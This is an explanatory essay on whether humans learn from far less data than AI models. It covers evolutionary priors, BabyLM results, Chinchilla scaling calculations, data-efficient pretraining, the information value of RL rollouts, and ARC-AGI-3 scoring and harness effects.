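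The genome is too small to hold as much knowledge as a language model's parameters, but it could still hold a strong prior, which can be much smaller than a trained network. The genome has room for six billion bits, while all the language a person meets by 18 comes to about 1.1 billion, at four bits per token. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, and Patel notes that just 1–2% codes for proteins, but even a small part could greatly narrow the possibilities a learner has to consider.

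Joshua Tenenbaum, who heads a group at MIT that studies how people think, believes that children have a head start. "Humans are intelligent from the start", he says in MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *What children can teach us about building better AI*, whereas AI systems start out knowing nothing and become very capable later. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good goals for it to pursue, and that the equivalent of training still happens within a lifetime. These views are compatible, and on both of them children learn from less data partly because of how humans evolved. Nobody has a way to express evolution's contribution as a number of training tokens.

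### What earlier experience adds

An adult who picks up a new video game in two minutes is using knowledge from outside the game. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much this matters by taking the knowledge away. They built a game with platforms, ladders, spikes, monsters and a key, and then changed its appearance in ways that left the underlying problem the same:

- They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, so that a ladder no longer looked like a ladder.
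- They added blocks that did nothing, which made it hard to tell what counted as an object.
- They covered the background with textures that hid which surfaces a player could stand on.
- They made things that behaved alike look different.
- They turned the game on its side, so that gravity pulled in an unfamiliar direction.

Several of these changes slowed people down even when made individually. When the researchers hid the main cues about objects all at once, the average time to finish rose from under two minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorising moves. Most of the changes hardly affected an RL agent tested on a smaller version of the game, because it had never used the cues. The agent did slow down when similar things no longer looked alike.

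Knowledge of ordinary objects made people at least ten times faster at this game. That is a lower limit on what experience contributes, because players who couldn't use this knowledge could still see, steer and expect objects to stay where they were. But a factor of ten is much smaller than the ratios for StarCraft or driving. The experiment shows that a fair comparison has to give both learners similar knowledge, but it doesn't show that the gap would then disappear.

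A reader who replied to Knoche cited a study that instead gave a program this knowledge. The program started with concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals, and it learned Atari-style games from nearly as little play as people need. Byrnes objected that the program did not use deep learning. The result supports the idea that a good prior saves data, but it doesn't show whether a neural network could acquire that prior and use it as effectively.

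Byrnes also disputed the argument about driving, though he agreed that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of practice with Waymo's entire data set is unfair. He said that no known learning algorithm could learn to drive like a person from 30 hours in a car, even if it first had the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read. If such an algorithm existed, he argued, somebody would have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

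Knoche answered that the network in a car has to run on a small computer, which may limit it more than the learning method does. He gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of continuous driving is 17,500 hours, less than a fifth of a teenager's waking life. If Knoche is right, the driving gap comes mostly from the size of the network, but nobody has tried training such a system. Byrnes has the stronger argument about existing systems, because it relies only on the fact that no such driver exists.

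### Models trained on a child's share of text

Researchers can measure the gap by training a model on as many words as a child hears and seeing what it learns. The BabyLM Challenge has done this every year since 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers treat the larger limit as the amount a child has heard by about age 13.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the most recent round with published findings. The standard collection of 100 million words contains 29 million from conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles. Most of the rest comes from an encyclopedia in simple English and from recorded dialogue. In earlier rounds, entrants could train on the same words as often as they liked, and those who made more passes did better. The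 organisers considered dozens or hundreds of repetitions unrealistic for a child and limited entrants to roughly ten passes.

Much of the scoring uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The model passes if it assigns the higher probability to the correct sentence. Other tests cover common-sense knowledge, made-up words and keeping track of which objects are in which box.

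The organisers of the first round reported that the winning designs outperformed models trained on trillions of words. In 2025, some entries beat baselines that included the previous year's winner, mostly by changing the network's design or its training goal. On tests of this kind, a model evidently doesn't need anything like 50,000 times a child's data to do well.

However, a model that beats other models may still fall short of people. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, reviewed BabyLM and related studies and concluded that models with a child's amount of data generally do not reach human level on tests of syntax. They also give several reasons why the comparison is kinder to the models than it looks:

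- **Repetition.** Ten passes through 100 million words make a billion words of exposure, about five times what Patel's count gives a person by adulthood. A child hears most sentences once.
- **Content.** Conversations with children made up only about 10% of the training text of the 2024 winner, which also used educational web pages and synthetic text. The 2025 winner in the 10-million-word category used none at all.
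- **The test.** A person can judge a single sentence without seeing the alternative, which is harder than choosing between two.

Training the models on text that resembles what children hear has had mixed effects on their scores, which counts against the idea that children learn quickly because adults speak to them simply. Arranging the text by hand from simple to complex hasn't consistently helped either, though Bazin and colleagues report large effects when the model's own progress determines the order. Children also influence what they learn by asking questions and exploring. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* says this could in theory explain the entire gap, but that what children choose to look into doesn't seem remarkable enough to do so.

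Training on images as well as text has not helped much either. In the 2024 round, no entry in the image-and-text category beat the organisers' baselines, and such models were still hard to train in 2025.

Frank is much more pessimistic about what a model can learn from a small amount of text. Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, reports an interview he gave to *MIT Technology Review* in August 2026. Frank said that toddlers start producing sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words, but if you train GPT-2 on 30 million, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid". He was not reporting an experiment, but his remark is consistent with the BabyLM results, because a model can recognise the better of two sentences long before it can write a sensible one. Toddlers also speak to get things and to tell people things, which grammar tests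 don't measure.

The most telling BabyLM result may be that models trained on so little data do not develop robust in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues concluded this when they looked into replacing the extra training that some tests require for each task with a prompt containing no examples. They cite earlier research which found that the mechanisms needed for in-context learning develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is 12 to 25 times as many tokens as a person encounters by age 18, by Patel's count, and young children can already follow an example. This ratio is much smaller than the headline figure of 50,000, but it concerns the ability to learn itself, whereas the headline figure also reflects an enormous store of facts.

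BabyLM (2026) kept both word limits for the fourth round and added a category for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese.

### Learning a concept from one example

In the number game, a psychology experiment, people see up to four numbers that share some property and judge which other numbers from 1 to 100 have it. For example, a person told that 16 is an "interesting" number will guess that 8 or 15 might be interesting too. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave the same task to OpenAI's o1-mini. They used 255 sets of examples, asked about all 100 numbers for each set and averaged the model's answers over ten trials. The human answers came from an existing data set in which at least nine people judged each number.

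They compared both with a Bayesian model, which weighs each possible concept by its initial plausibility and by how well it explains the examples. The concepts include rules, such as "multiples of 5", and ranges, such as "20 to 30". A concept that covers fewer numbers gets more weight if it includes all the examples. For example, there are 50 even numbers up to 100, so the chance of drawing 2 and then 8 from them is (1/50)², or 1 in 2,500. The chance of drawing the same numbers from the six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) is (1/6)², or 1 in 36. These examples therefore favour powers of two over even numbers by about 69 to 1, before the model accounts for each concept's initial plausibility.

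When people saw a single number, such as 15, they extended the concept both to nearby numbers and to multiples of 5. The model mostly stuck to the number it had been given. Its answers matched the formula's more closely as it saw more examples, and with four examples they matched about as closely as people's did. People matched the formula about equally well regardless of how many examples they saw.

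Bazigaran and Sohn then changed parts of the formula to see which version behaved most like each. The distances in the table run from 0, for identical answers, to 1.

| Version of the formula | Distance from people | Distance from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Best balance between rules and ranges | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No prior, only the best-fitting concept | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The version without a prior matched people worst and o1-mini best, which would explain o1-mini's caution. The concept that best fits the single example 15 is a range containing only 15, because it predicts that example with certainty. A learner needs a prior to see that such a concept is unlikely to be asked about.

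But the model's caution isn't exactly a mistake, since one number doesn't determine the answer. The experiment measures how closely the model's guesses resemble people's, and only indirectly how fast it learns. Bazigaran and Sohn also tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model, which generalized less well than o1-mini. All of these models are now old, and Bazigaran and Sohn call for tests of newer ones.

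Small changes to a test can also reverse its result. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment that tests whether models match "holds" to "the man" in sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". Several early models did worse than chance and people did better, but the people had received instructions and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen repeated the test in 2024 with two example sentences in the prompt, a model with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people, and a model ten times larger did better on almost all the sentences. Lappin still concludes that models are mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalizing in reasoning tasks, where the models' scores drop quickly on material unlike their training data.

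### What remains of the gap

| What the comparison counts | Person | Machine | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All language, from the start | 200 million tokens by 18 | 10–100 trillion tokens | 50,000 to 500,000 times, at unequal skill |
| Language and senses, in Patel's tokens | 10–100 billion by 18 | 10–100 trillion | 100 to 10,000 times |
| Vision against text, in bits | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ by age 12 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | None: the child has 15 times more |
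| Driving, including childhood | 93,000 hours | 6.7–330 million hours on the road | 70 to 3,600 times |
| StarCraft II | Less than a year | About 13,300 years | More than 13,000 times, at unequal skill |
| Grammar from a child's amount of text | 10–100 million words | The same words, about ten times over | Models generally below people |
| A number concept, from examples in a prompt | One example | Up to four, for o1-mini | A few examples |
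| One more skill, after education or pretraining | One course or teacher | Hundreds of experts, by Patel's account | Apparently large, but unmeasured |

The last row is the most relevant to general intelligence. The argument that a general intelligence must learn from little data is about situations that are new to it, in which it can use whatever it already knows. Evolution and childhood prepare a person for such situations, as pretraining prepares a model. Whether one preparation took more data than the other doesn't affect how well the person or the model copes with the next unfamiliar problem, though it does affect the cost of building the model and may tell us something about how brains work.

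The number game also tests models after pretraining, but learning from four examples in a game is very different from learning a job. The evidence for jobs is mainly what developers spend on experts, which doesn't show how little would have been enough. A better test would give educated adults and a pretrained model the same course in a skill that is new to all of them, and plot what each can do after every lesson.

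## Whether larger models and more training can close the gap

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that larger models reach a given level of error with less text than smaller ones. People may therefore learn from so little text simply because their brains are so large.

A human brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion synapses. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel guesses that a leading model has about 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 20 to 30 times as large. On this view, the brain is an enormous model trained on very little data, which makes sense because an animal can grow more connections but can't live long enough to gather far more data.

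Nobody knows whether a synapse is equivalent to one parameter. Beniaguev and colleagues found in 2021 that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single brain cell, so a synapse may be equivalent to more than one. But much of what the network imitated may not matter for thinking. We can avoid the question by asking how much less data an infinitely large model would need.

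### The saving from infinite size

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models in 2022 and fitted a scaling law to the results. It is known as the Chinchilla formula, after a model they then built:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- **L** is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For each token, the error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
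- **N** is the number of parameters, and **D** is the number of training tokens.
- **E** is the loss that would remain with infinite size and infinite data, because text is partly unpredictable.
- **A** and **a** determine how much error comes from limited size and how fast it shrinks as the model grows. **B** and **b** do the same for limited data.

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. A compute-optimal model divides a fixed amount of computation between size and data so that the loss is as low as possible. Suppose we make a model 1% larger and train it on 1% less data. The size error falls by about a% of itself, and the data error rises by about b% of itself. At the best division these changes cancel out, so

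a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size error is therefore b/a times the data error, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.

An infinitely large model has no size error. It can reach the same loss with a data error as large as both errors combined. If it needs D′ tokens, then

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

and solving for the saving gives

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

Only the two exponents matter, but the published ones were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its own fitting program had stopped too early. The original constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla itself.

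| Fit | E | A | a | B | b | Data saved by infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Corrected | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives it a loss of about 1.97, of which only 0.16 comes from its limited size and training data. An infinitely large model would need about 190 billion tokens to reach the same loss, still more than 900 times the 200 million a person encounters by age 18.

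Making a compute-optimal model 20 times larger, which is the brain's size advantage on Patel's figures, cuts the data it needs to about a quarter. Making the model even larger, even infinitely large, would reduce the data by less than another factor of two.

Patel rounds the saving up to about ten times. He thinks people are thousands to millions of times as sample-efficient as models, so he concludes that size alone can't explain the difference and that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether".

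### How far the formula can be trusted

Patel's calculation starts from a compute-optimal model, but developers rarely train models that way. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains that when developers include the cost of running a model, they save money by training a smaller one on more tokens. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Much of that data makes up for the model's small size. By the Chinchilla formula, an infinitely large model could match it with 80 to 170 times less data, depending on which constants we use.

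Part of the headline gap reflects a choice to save money on running models, and larger models could remove more of it than Patel's factor of ten suggests. But even an infinitely large model would still need 90 to 190 billion tokens, hundreds of times as many as a person gets.

The formula might also have the wrong shape. It adds the two errors together, so the benefit of extra data doesn't depend on the model's size. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this works well in the middle of the range but goes wrong when a model is very large for its data or very small for it. An infinitely large model is the extreme case. They suggest

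L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

which is the Chinchilla formula when k is 1. Kaplan and colleagues had used a similar outer power in 2020. With k between about 0.3 and 0.45, the new formula predicted the loss of larger runs more accurately on both of the main sets of training runs that Videau and colleagues examined.

The power k changes which exponents fit best but not the formula for the saving, since two models have equal loss whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal.

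| Training runs | Saving, Chinchilla formula | Saving, formula with k |
|---|---|---|
| First set (404 runs) | 14 times | 7.7 times |
| Second set (134 runs) | 8.1 times | 2.7 times |

The savings in the table, which follow from the exponents that Videau and colleagues report, vary a good deal, but none is close to a thousandfold. A dispute about how to count Chinchilla's parameters doesn't change this, because *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold under three ways of counting them.

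The five training runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, which in this respect are the most like a brain, did even worse than the formula predicts. Besiroglu and colleagues left them out of their main fit because the losses were unusually high, up to 70% above those of models trained with similar amounts of computation. These runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whereas a person who has encountered 200 million tokens and has 100 trillion synapses has about 0.000002 tokens per synapse.

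A harder problem is that equal loss doesn't mean equal skill. The corrected formula predicts a loss of about 3.74 for a model with 100 trillion parameters that reads 200 million tokens once. It predicts the same loss for a compute-optimal model with around 50 million parameters and 1.4 billion training tokens. The second model is tiny by current standards, and an 18-year-old can do a great deal that it can't. Yet people are worse than language models at predicting the next token, so the 18-year-old's loss would probably be unimpressive too.

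Patel is therefore right that making today's models larger, without changing anything else, won't let them learn as much from 200 million tokens as a person knows at 18. That could be because people have a better learning algorithm, but they also have senses, a body and whatever evolution supplied, and a formula fitted to text can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the algorithm.

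### Training with little data and plenty of computation

The Chinchilla formula describes models that train on each piece of text about once, but a model can also go over the same text several times, as a person might reread a good textbook. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as the same amount of new text. After that, the benefit of further passes quickly faded.

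For most of the history of language models, developers had little reason to make models learn more from each page of text. That is changing, because spending on computation for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by about 3%. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could become on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. They trained their models on 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for a person.

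With standard methods, a model that was too large or made too many passes over the training text started to memorise it and became worse at predicting new text. Kim and colleagues prevented this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training. Their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, larger models always predicted new text better.

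They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns, so the average can beat a single model with as many parameters as all of them combined. The savings below are relative to the best model they could train with standard methods, which already included repeating the data.

| Method | Measured saving | Estimated saving with unlimited computation |
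|---|---|---|
| One model with strong weight decay | 2.09 times | 2.29 times |
| Average of several models | 3.75 times, with five models | 5.17 times |

The measured savings are more reliable than the estimated limit for averaging. That estimate came from fitting curves to the results for different numbers of models, then fitting another curve to the values those curves were approaching.

Using the result doesn't require running all the models. Kim and colleagues had eight models generate text, trained one small model on that text and the original data, and kept 83% of the benefit.

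Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, took the idea further. Solomonoff induction inspired them to combine many explanations of the data instead of relying on one, since a training run can produce many different models that each explain the data fairly well. Their method works in three steps:

1. The training run repeatedly speeds up and slows down. At the end of each cycle, when the model has settled, they save a copy.
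2. Each new copy learns both from the text and from the predictions of the copy before it.
3. They test the copies on text that none of them has seen, and give more weight to those that correct the others' mistakes.

The model had 1.8 billion parameters and trained on only 100 million tokens of text. Its loss was 3.80 after one ordinary pass and 3.37 after four. The full method, with 960 passes in total, lowered it to 2.99. A simple reference recipe would have needed an estimated 12.9 times as much text to reach that loss, and about 16 times as much to match the average score on three tests of science and common sense.

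The two papers compare against different recipes, so these figures don't show that the 2026 method is more than twice as good as the one from 2025. Mandal and colleagues found that averaging eight separately trained models already gave a roughly tenfold saving on their scale. Their best results also require running many models for every prediction, although they expect a single model could learn to imitate the group.

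Other methods make up for limited data with outside help. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding text another model had generated from the original data cut the amount of data needed by a factor of up to 1.8, but that other model had itself trained on trillions of tokens.

All these experiments are small, and it is unclear whether the savings would continue at the scale of a leading model. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict about the same savings with more. But in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) found that computation became a poorer substitute for data as the model and the data set grew, in models of up to 600 million parameters. They studied repetition and paraphrasing, so averaging many models might scale better.

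The most relevant result for learning a new skill comes from Kim and colleagues, who continued training an existing model on mathematical text. An average of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on three maths tests, while a single model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. Some of the saving came from better training settings, which the model trained on 73 billion tokens did not have. Smaller batches alone raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

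The data gap of 50,000 times or more compares people and models at unequal skill. Models might need much less extra data just to learn as flexibly as a child. In-context learning, for example, seems to start after a model has seen only 12 to 25 times as many tokens as a person encounters by age 18. If the new methods' data savings of 5 to 17 times also applied to in-context learning, they would remove much of that difference. The experiments measured loss and test scores, so they don't show whether this happens.

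### How much a rollout can teach

Scaling laws for pretraining say little about RL. If a checker reports only whether an attempt passed or failed, each rollout gives the model at most one bit of information about how well it did. The average depends on p, the model's chance of success:

bits per rollout = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Chance of success | Average bits per rollout | Rollouts per success, on average |
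|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1,000 |

When a model succeeds on 1% of rollouts, a success provides 6.6 bits of information and a failure only 0.014 bits. Because almost all rollouts fail, the average is low, at about 0.08 bits per rollout.

Pretraining provides far more information per token than training on whether a rollout succeeded. A loss of 1.97 nats is about 2.8 bits per token, so 10,000 tokens of text can provide about 28,000 bits, while a rollout of the same length provides one bit at most. The difference grows with longer tasks, because the model may generate a million tokens before it receives that one bit.

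Most of the information in a page of text concerns which words the writer happened to choose, while the result of a rollout concerns what the developer wants the model to do. Developers can also score separate steps or give partial credit. For these reasons, we shouldn't conclude that RL is 28,000 times less efficient. Still, a person who fails a task usually learns more than the fact that they failed. A cook who burns a sauce, for example, can see after one attempt that the heat was too high.

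Larger models can also make later learning more efficient. If better pretraining raises a model's initial chance of success at a new task from 1% to 10%, each attempt provides almost six times as much information, and the first success comes after about 10 attempts instead of 100. Scale helps least with tasks unlike anything in pretraining, where even a large model might almost never succeed.

### The cost of further gains from RL

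The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that gains from RL will soon require very large increases in computation. He compared charts that OpenAI had published for its o1 model, which learned through RL to reason at length before answering. A tenfold increase in RL computation raised the model's score about half as much as a tenfold increase in the computation it used to answer. Ord therefore estimated that 10,000 times as much RL brings the same benefit as 100 times as much computation when answering. He also estimated that an improvement like that from one generation of GPT models to the next would take about a million times as much RL.

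Early gains were cheap because developers had spent so little on RL. If RL makes up 1% of the cost of training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once RL makes up half the cost, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord calculated that if developers scaled up RL again by the same factor as they already had, they would need a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

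Amodei describes a curve of the same shape but expects larger gains from it. Ord's estimate assumes the methods stay the same, and they probably won't. At the rate Dorner measured for Atari games, a million-fold improvement in sample efficiency would take about 18 years, though RL for language models is newer and might improve faster.

The estimate also relies on charts for one kind of problem. A developer who has little left to gain from training a model on maths can turn to accounting, where the model starts lower and the first improvements take less training. Progress can continue this way for as long as there are valuable skills left to train. But the model doesn't become a more efficient learner unless training on one skill reduces the training needed for the next.

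### Whether gains carry over to other tasks

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel writes that it isn't clear that models have become much more sample-efficient in training over the last few years. He thinks developers have mainly given them more and better data. As evidence, he cites an Epoch AI report that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A competitor can train on a leading model's answers, but can't learn its developer's training techniques from them. Patel argues that catching up would be harder if those techniques were driving progress.

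The short delay is some evidence for Patel's claim that data drives progress, but it could also be short because competitors read the same papers, hire from the same small group of researchers and may discover the same methods independently. Even if Patel is right, some of that data could be making models better at learning other things.

The money developers spend on experts for each skill is ambiguous for a similar reason. It could mean that training on law does nothing for accounting, or that the model is already fairly good at accounting but customers want it to be very good.

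A developer could separate these possibilities by leaving accounting out of the initial RL training. One copy of a model would train on ten other kinds of office work and a second copy on a hundred, with the same total number of rollouts. Both would then train on accounting. If the second copy was better at accounting before training on it, some of its skill would have carried over. If it also needed fewer rollouts for each further improvement, the broader training would have made it a better learner, which is what Amodei's argument requires.

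## Whether learning within a single task counts

A model can also learn a task from its prompt, without further training. Some people conclude that trained models are already sample-efficient where it matters, and that pretraining is their equivalent of evolution and childhood.

Sceptics reply that the task may not be new to the model, because its training data is so large that it probably includes something similar. They add that a model loses what it learned when the session ends.

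### Puzzles with a few examples

Chollet's ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, test this kind of learning. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) also describes ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025.

CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters, solved some of these puzzles without any pretraining. For each puzzle, it starts from random values and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It solved 20% of one set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 4% of ARC-AGI-2. A neural network whose design suits the problem can therefore learn some abstract rules even if a handful of grids is all the data it has ever seen.

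Large commercial models later did far better, but their scores became hard to interpret. The puzzle files use a number for each colour. When testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think only the numbers, without mentioning ARC, it named the correct colours in its reasoning. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After that, few puzzles of this type are really new to the model. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says it believes this has happened to both sets, whether or not anyone intended it.

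### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told what these actions do or how to win and has to find out by trying them. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable objects such as keys and flowers. They rely only on ideas children acquire very early, for example that objects persist, that things fall or bounce, and that some things pursue goals. Much of what adults know, and most of what a language model has read, therefore doesn't help players.

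The score measures action efficiency. For each level that the model completes,

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

If a person needs 20 actions and the model needs 40, the score is (20/40)², or 25%. The foundation squares the ratio because it considered 50% too generous for taking twice as many actions as a person. It normally stops a model after five times the human number of actions, when finishing the level would earn only 4%. A model that uses fewer actions than a person can score up to 115% on a level. Only moves in the game count, so thinking time between them doesn't affect the score.

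The foundation had ten members of the public play each game for the first time. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions used by those who completed it. If an even number of people completed the level, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts.

Later levels count for more, because a player can sometimes get through the first one by luck. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Suppose people need 20 actions on every level:

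| Level | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution to the game's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 25 | 64% | 2/15 | 8.5% |
| 3 | 40 | 25% | 3/15 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 40 | 25% | 4/15 | 6.7% |
| 5 | Not completed | 0% | 5/15 | 0% |

This model completed four of the five levels but scored only 27%. A game's score also can't exceed the combined weight of the completed levels, so a player who missed only the last level would get at most 67%, however efficient they were. The overall score is the average across all games.

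A score of 100% is better than most people would do. The human baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level. The foundation accepted a game if at least two of the ten testers completed it, so its statement that humans can solve every game doesn't mean that each person can. OpenAI estimated from the records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

Twenty-five of the games are public. The foundation keeps 55 hidden for testing commercial models and another 55 hidden for a competition. The hidden games are harder and work differently from the public ones, so success on them is better evidence of learning.

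### The scores in 2026

The best model scored 0.5% at release, and by September the best score was 99.9%. Part of that rise came from a change in the harness, the software around the model that determines what it can see, do and remember.

| Date | Model | Harness | Score on hidden games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, as rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
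| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two earlier models failed, based on 160 replays. The models often identified what an action did but not how it could help. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 identified within six moves that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never combined them to copy the target picture. The models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Frogger. They sometimes completed a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character, then got stuck on the second, which required the real rule.

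Some of the trouble came from the harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest moves too.

OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol again with two settings that it uses in its products. One kept the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised the history when it grew too long. The model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it gave the model no hints about the games.

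When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
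| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But both figures come from the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, and ARC Prize gives no equivalent for the Standard harness.

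Which harness is fairer depends on what we want to know. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same treatment. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But people don't forget their reasoning after every move, so the Provider Adapter is a better test of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person.

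TNW objects that the 99.9% result belongs to an assembled system and not to the model that OpenAI sells. This objection would be serious if the system contained strategies for the games, but the Provider Adapter supplies only memory, through features that any developer can use. The foundation had seen the effect of game-specific strategies in early testing, when a harness written with knowledge of a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

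Results since September are less well established. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists several systems at or near 100%, but their developers reported those scores themselves, on the public games. Banwait's own system ran a freely downloadable model on a single graphics processor with no internet connection. It scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, compared with 1.21 for the winner of the first stage. That is a large improvement, but systems running on such limited hardware are still far from human efficiency.

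### What makes a system good at the games

Astra kept track of the games in a shorthand it invented as it played. One note recorded a plan to extend one coloured mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2 and then shorten the first to 1. ARC Prize describes such notes as compact world models. Several research groups have tested whether models do better when they must write their world model as a program.

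Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, had a language model write a program that predicts what each action will do. Their harness then works in four steps:

1. The model writes or revises the program.
2. The harness replays every past move through the program and reports any wrong predictions.
3. The model searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that should reach its goal, which uses up no moves in the real game.
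4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

This resembles model-based RL, except that the world model is a program and the language model's parameters never change. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% on the public games with an ordinary coding harness and 99.2% with Schema. It completed all 25 games with 57% as many actions as people needed.

To find out which steps mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest public games.

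| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 72.9% |
| No replay of past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| World model in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No check of predictions during play | 52.4% |

The largest loss came from letting the model continue after a wrong prediction. In one game, the player must refuel at stations that each work only once. Without the check, the model treated them as reusable, took 42 more actions after its first wrong prediction, and ran out of energy at an empty station.

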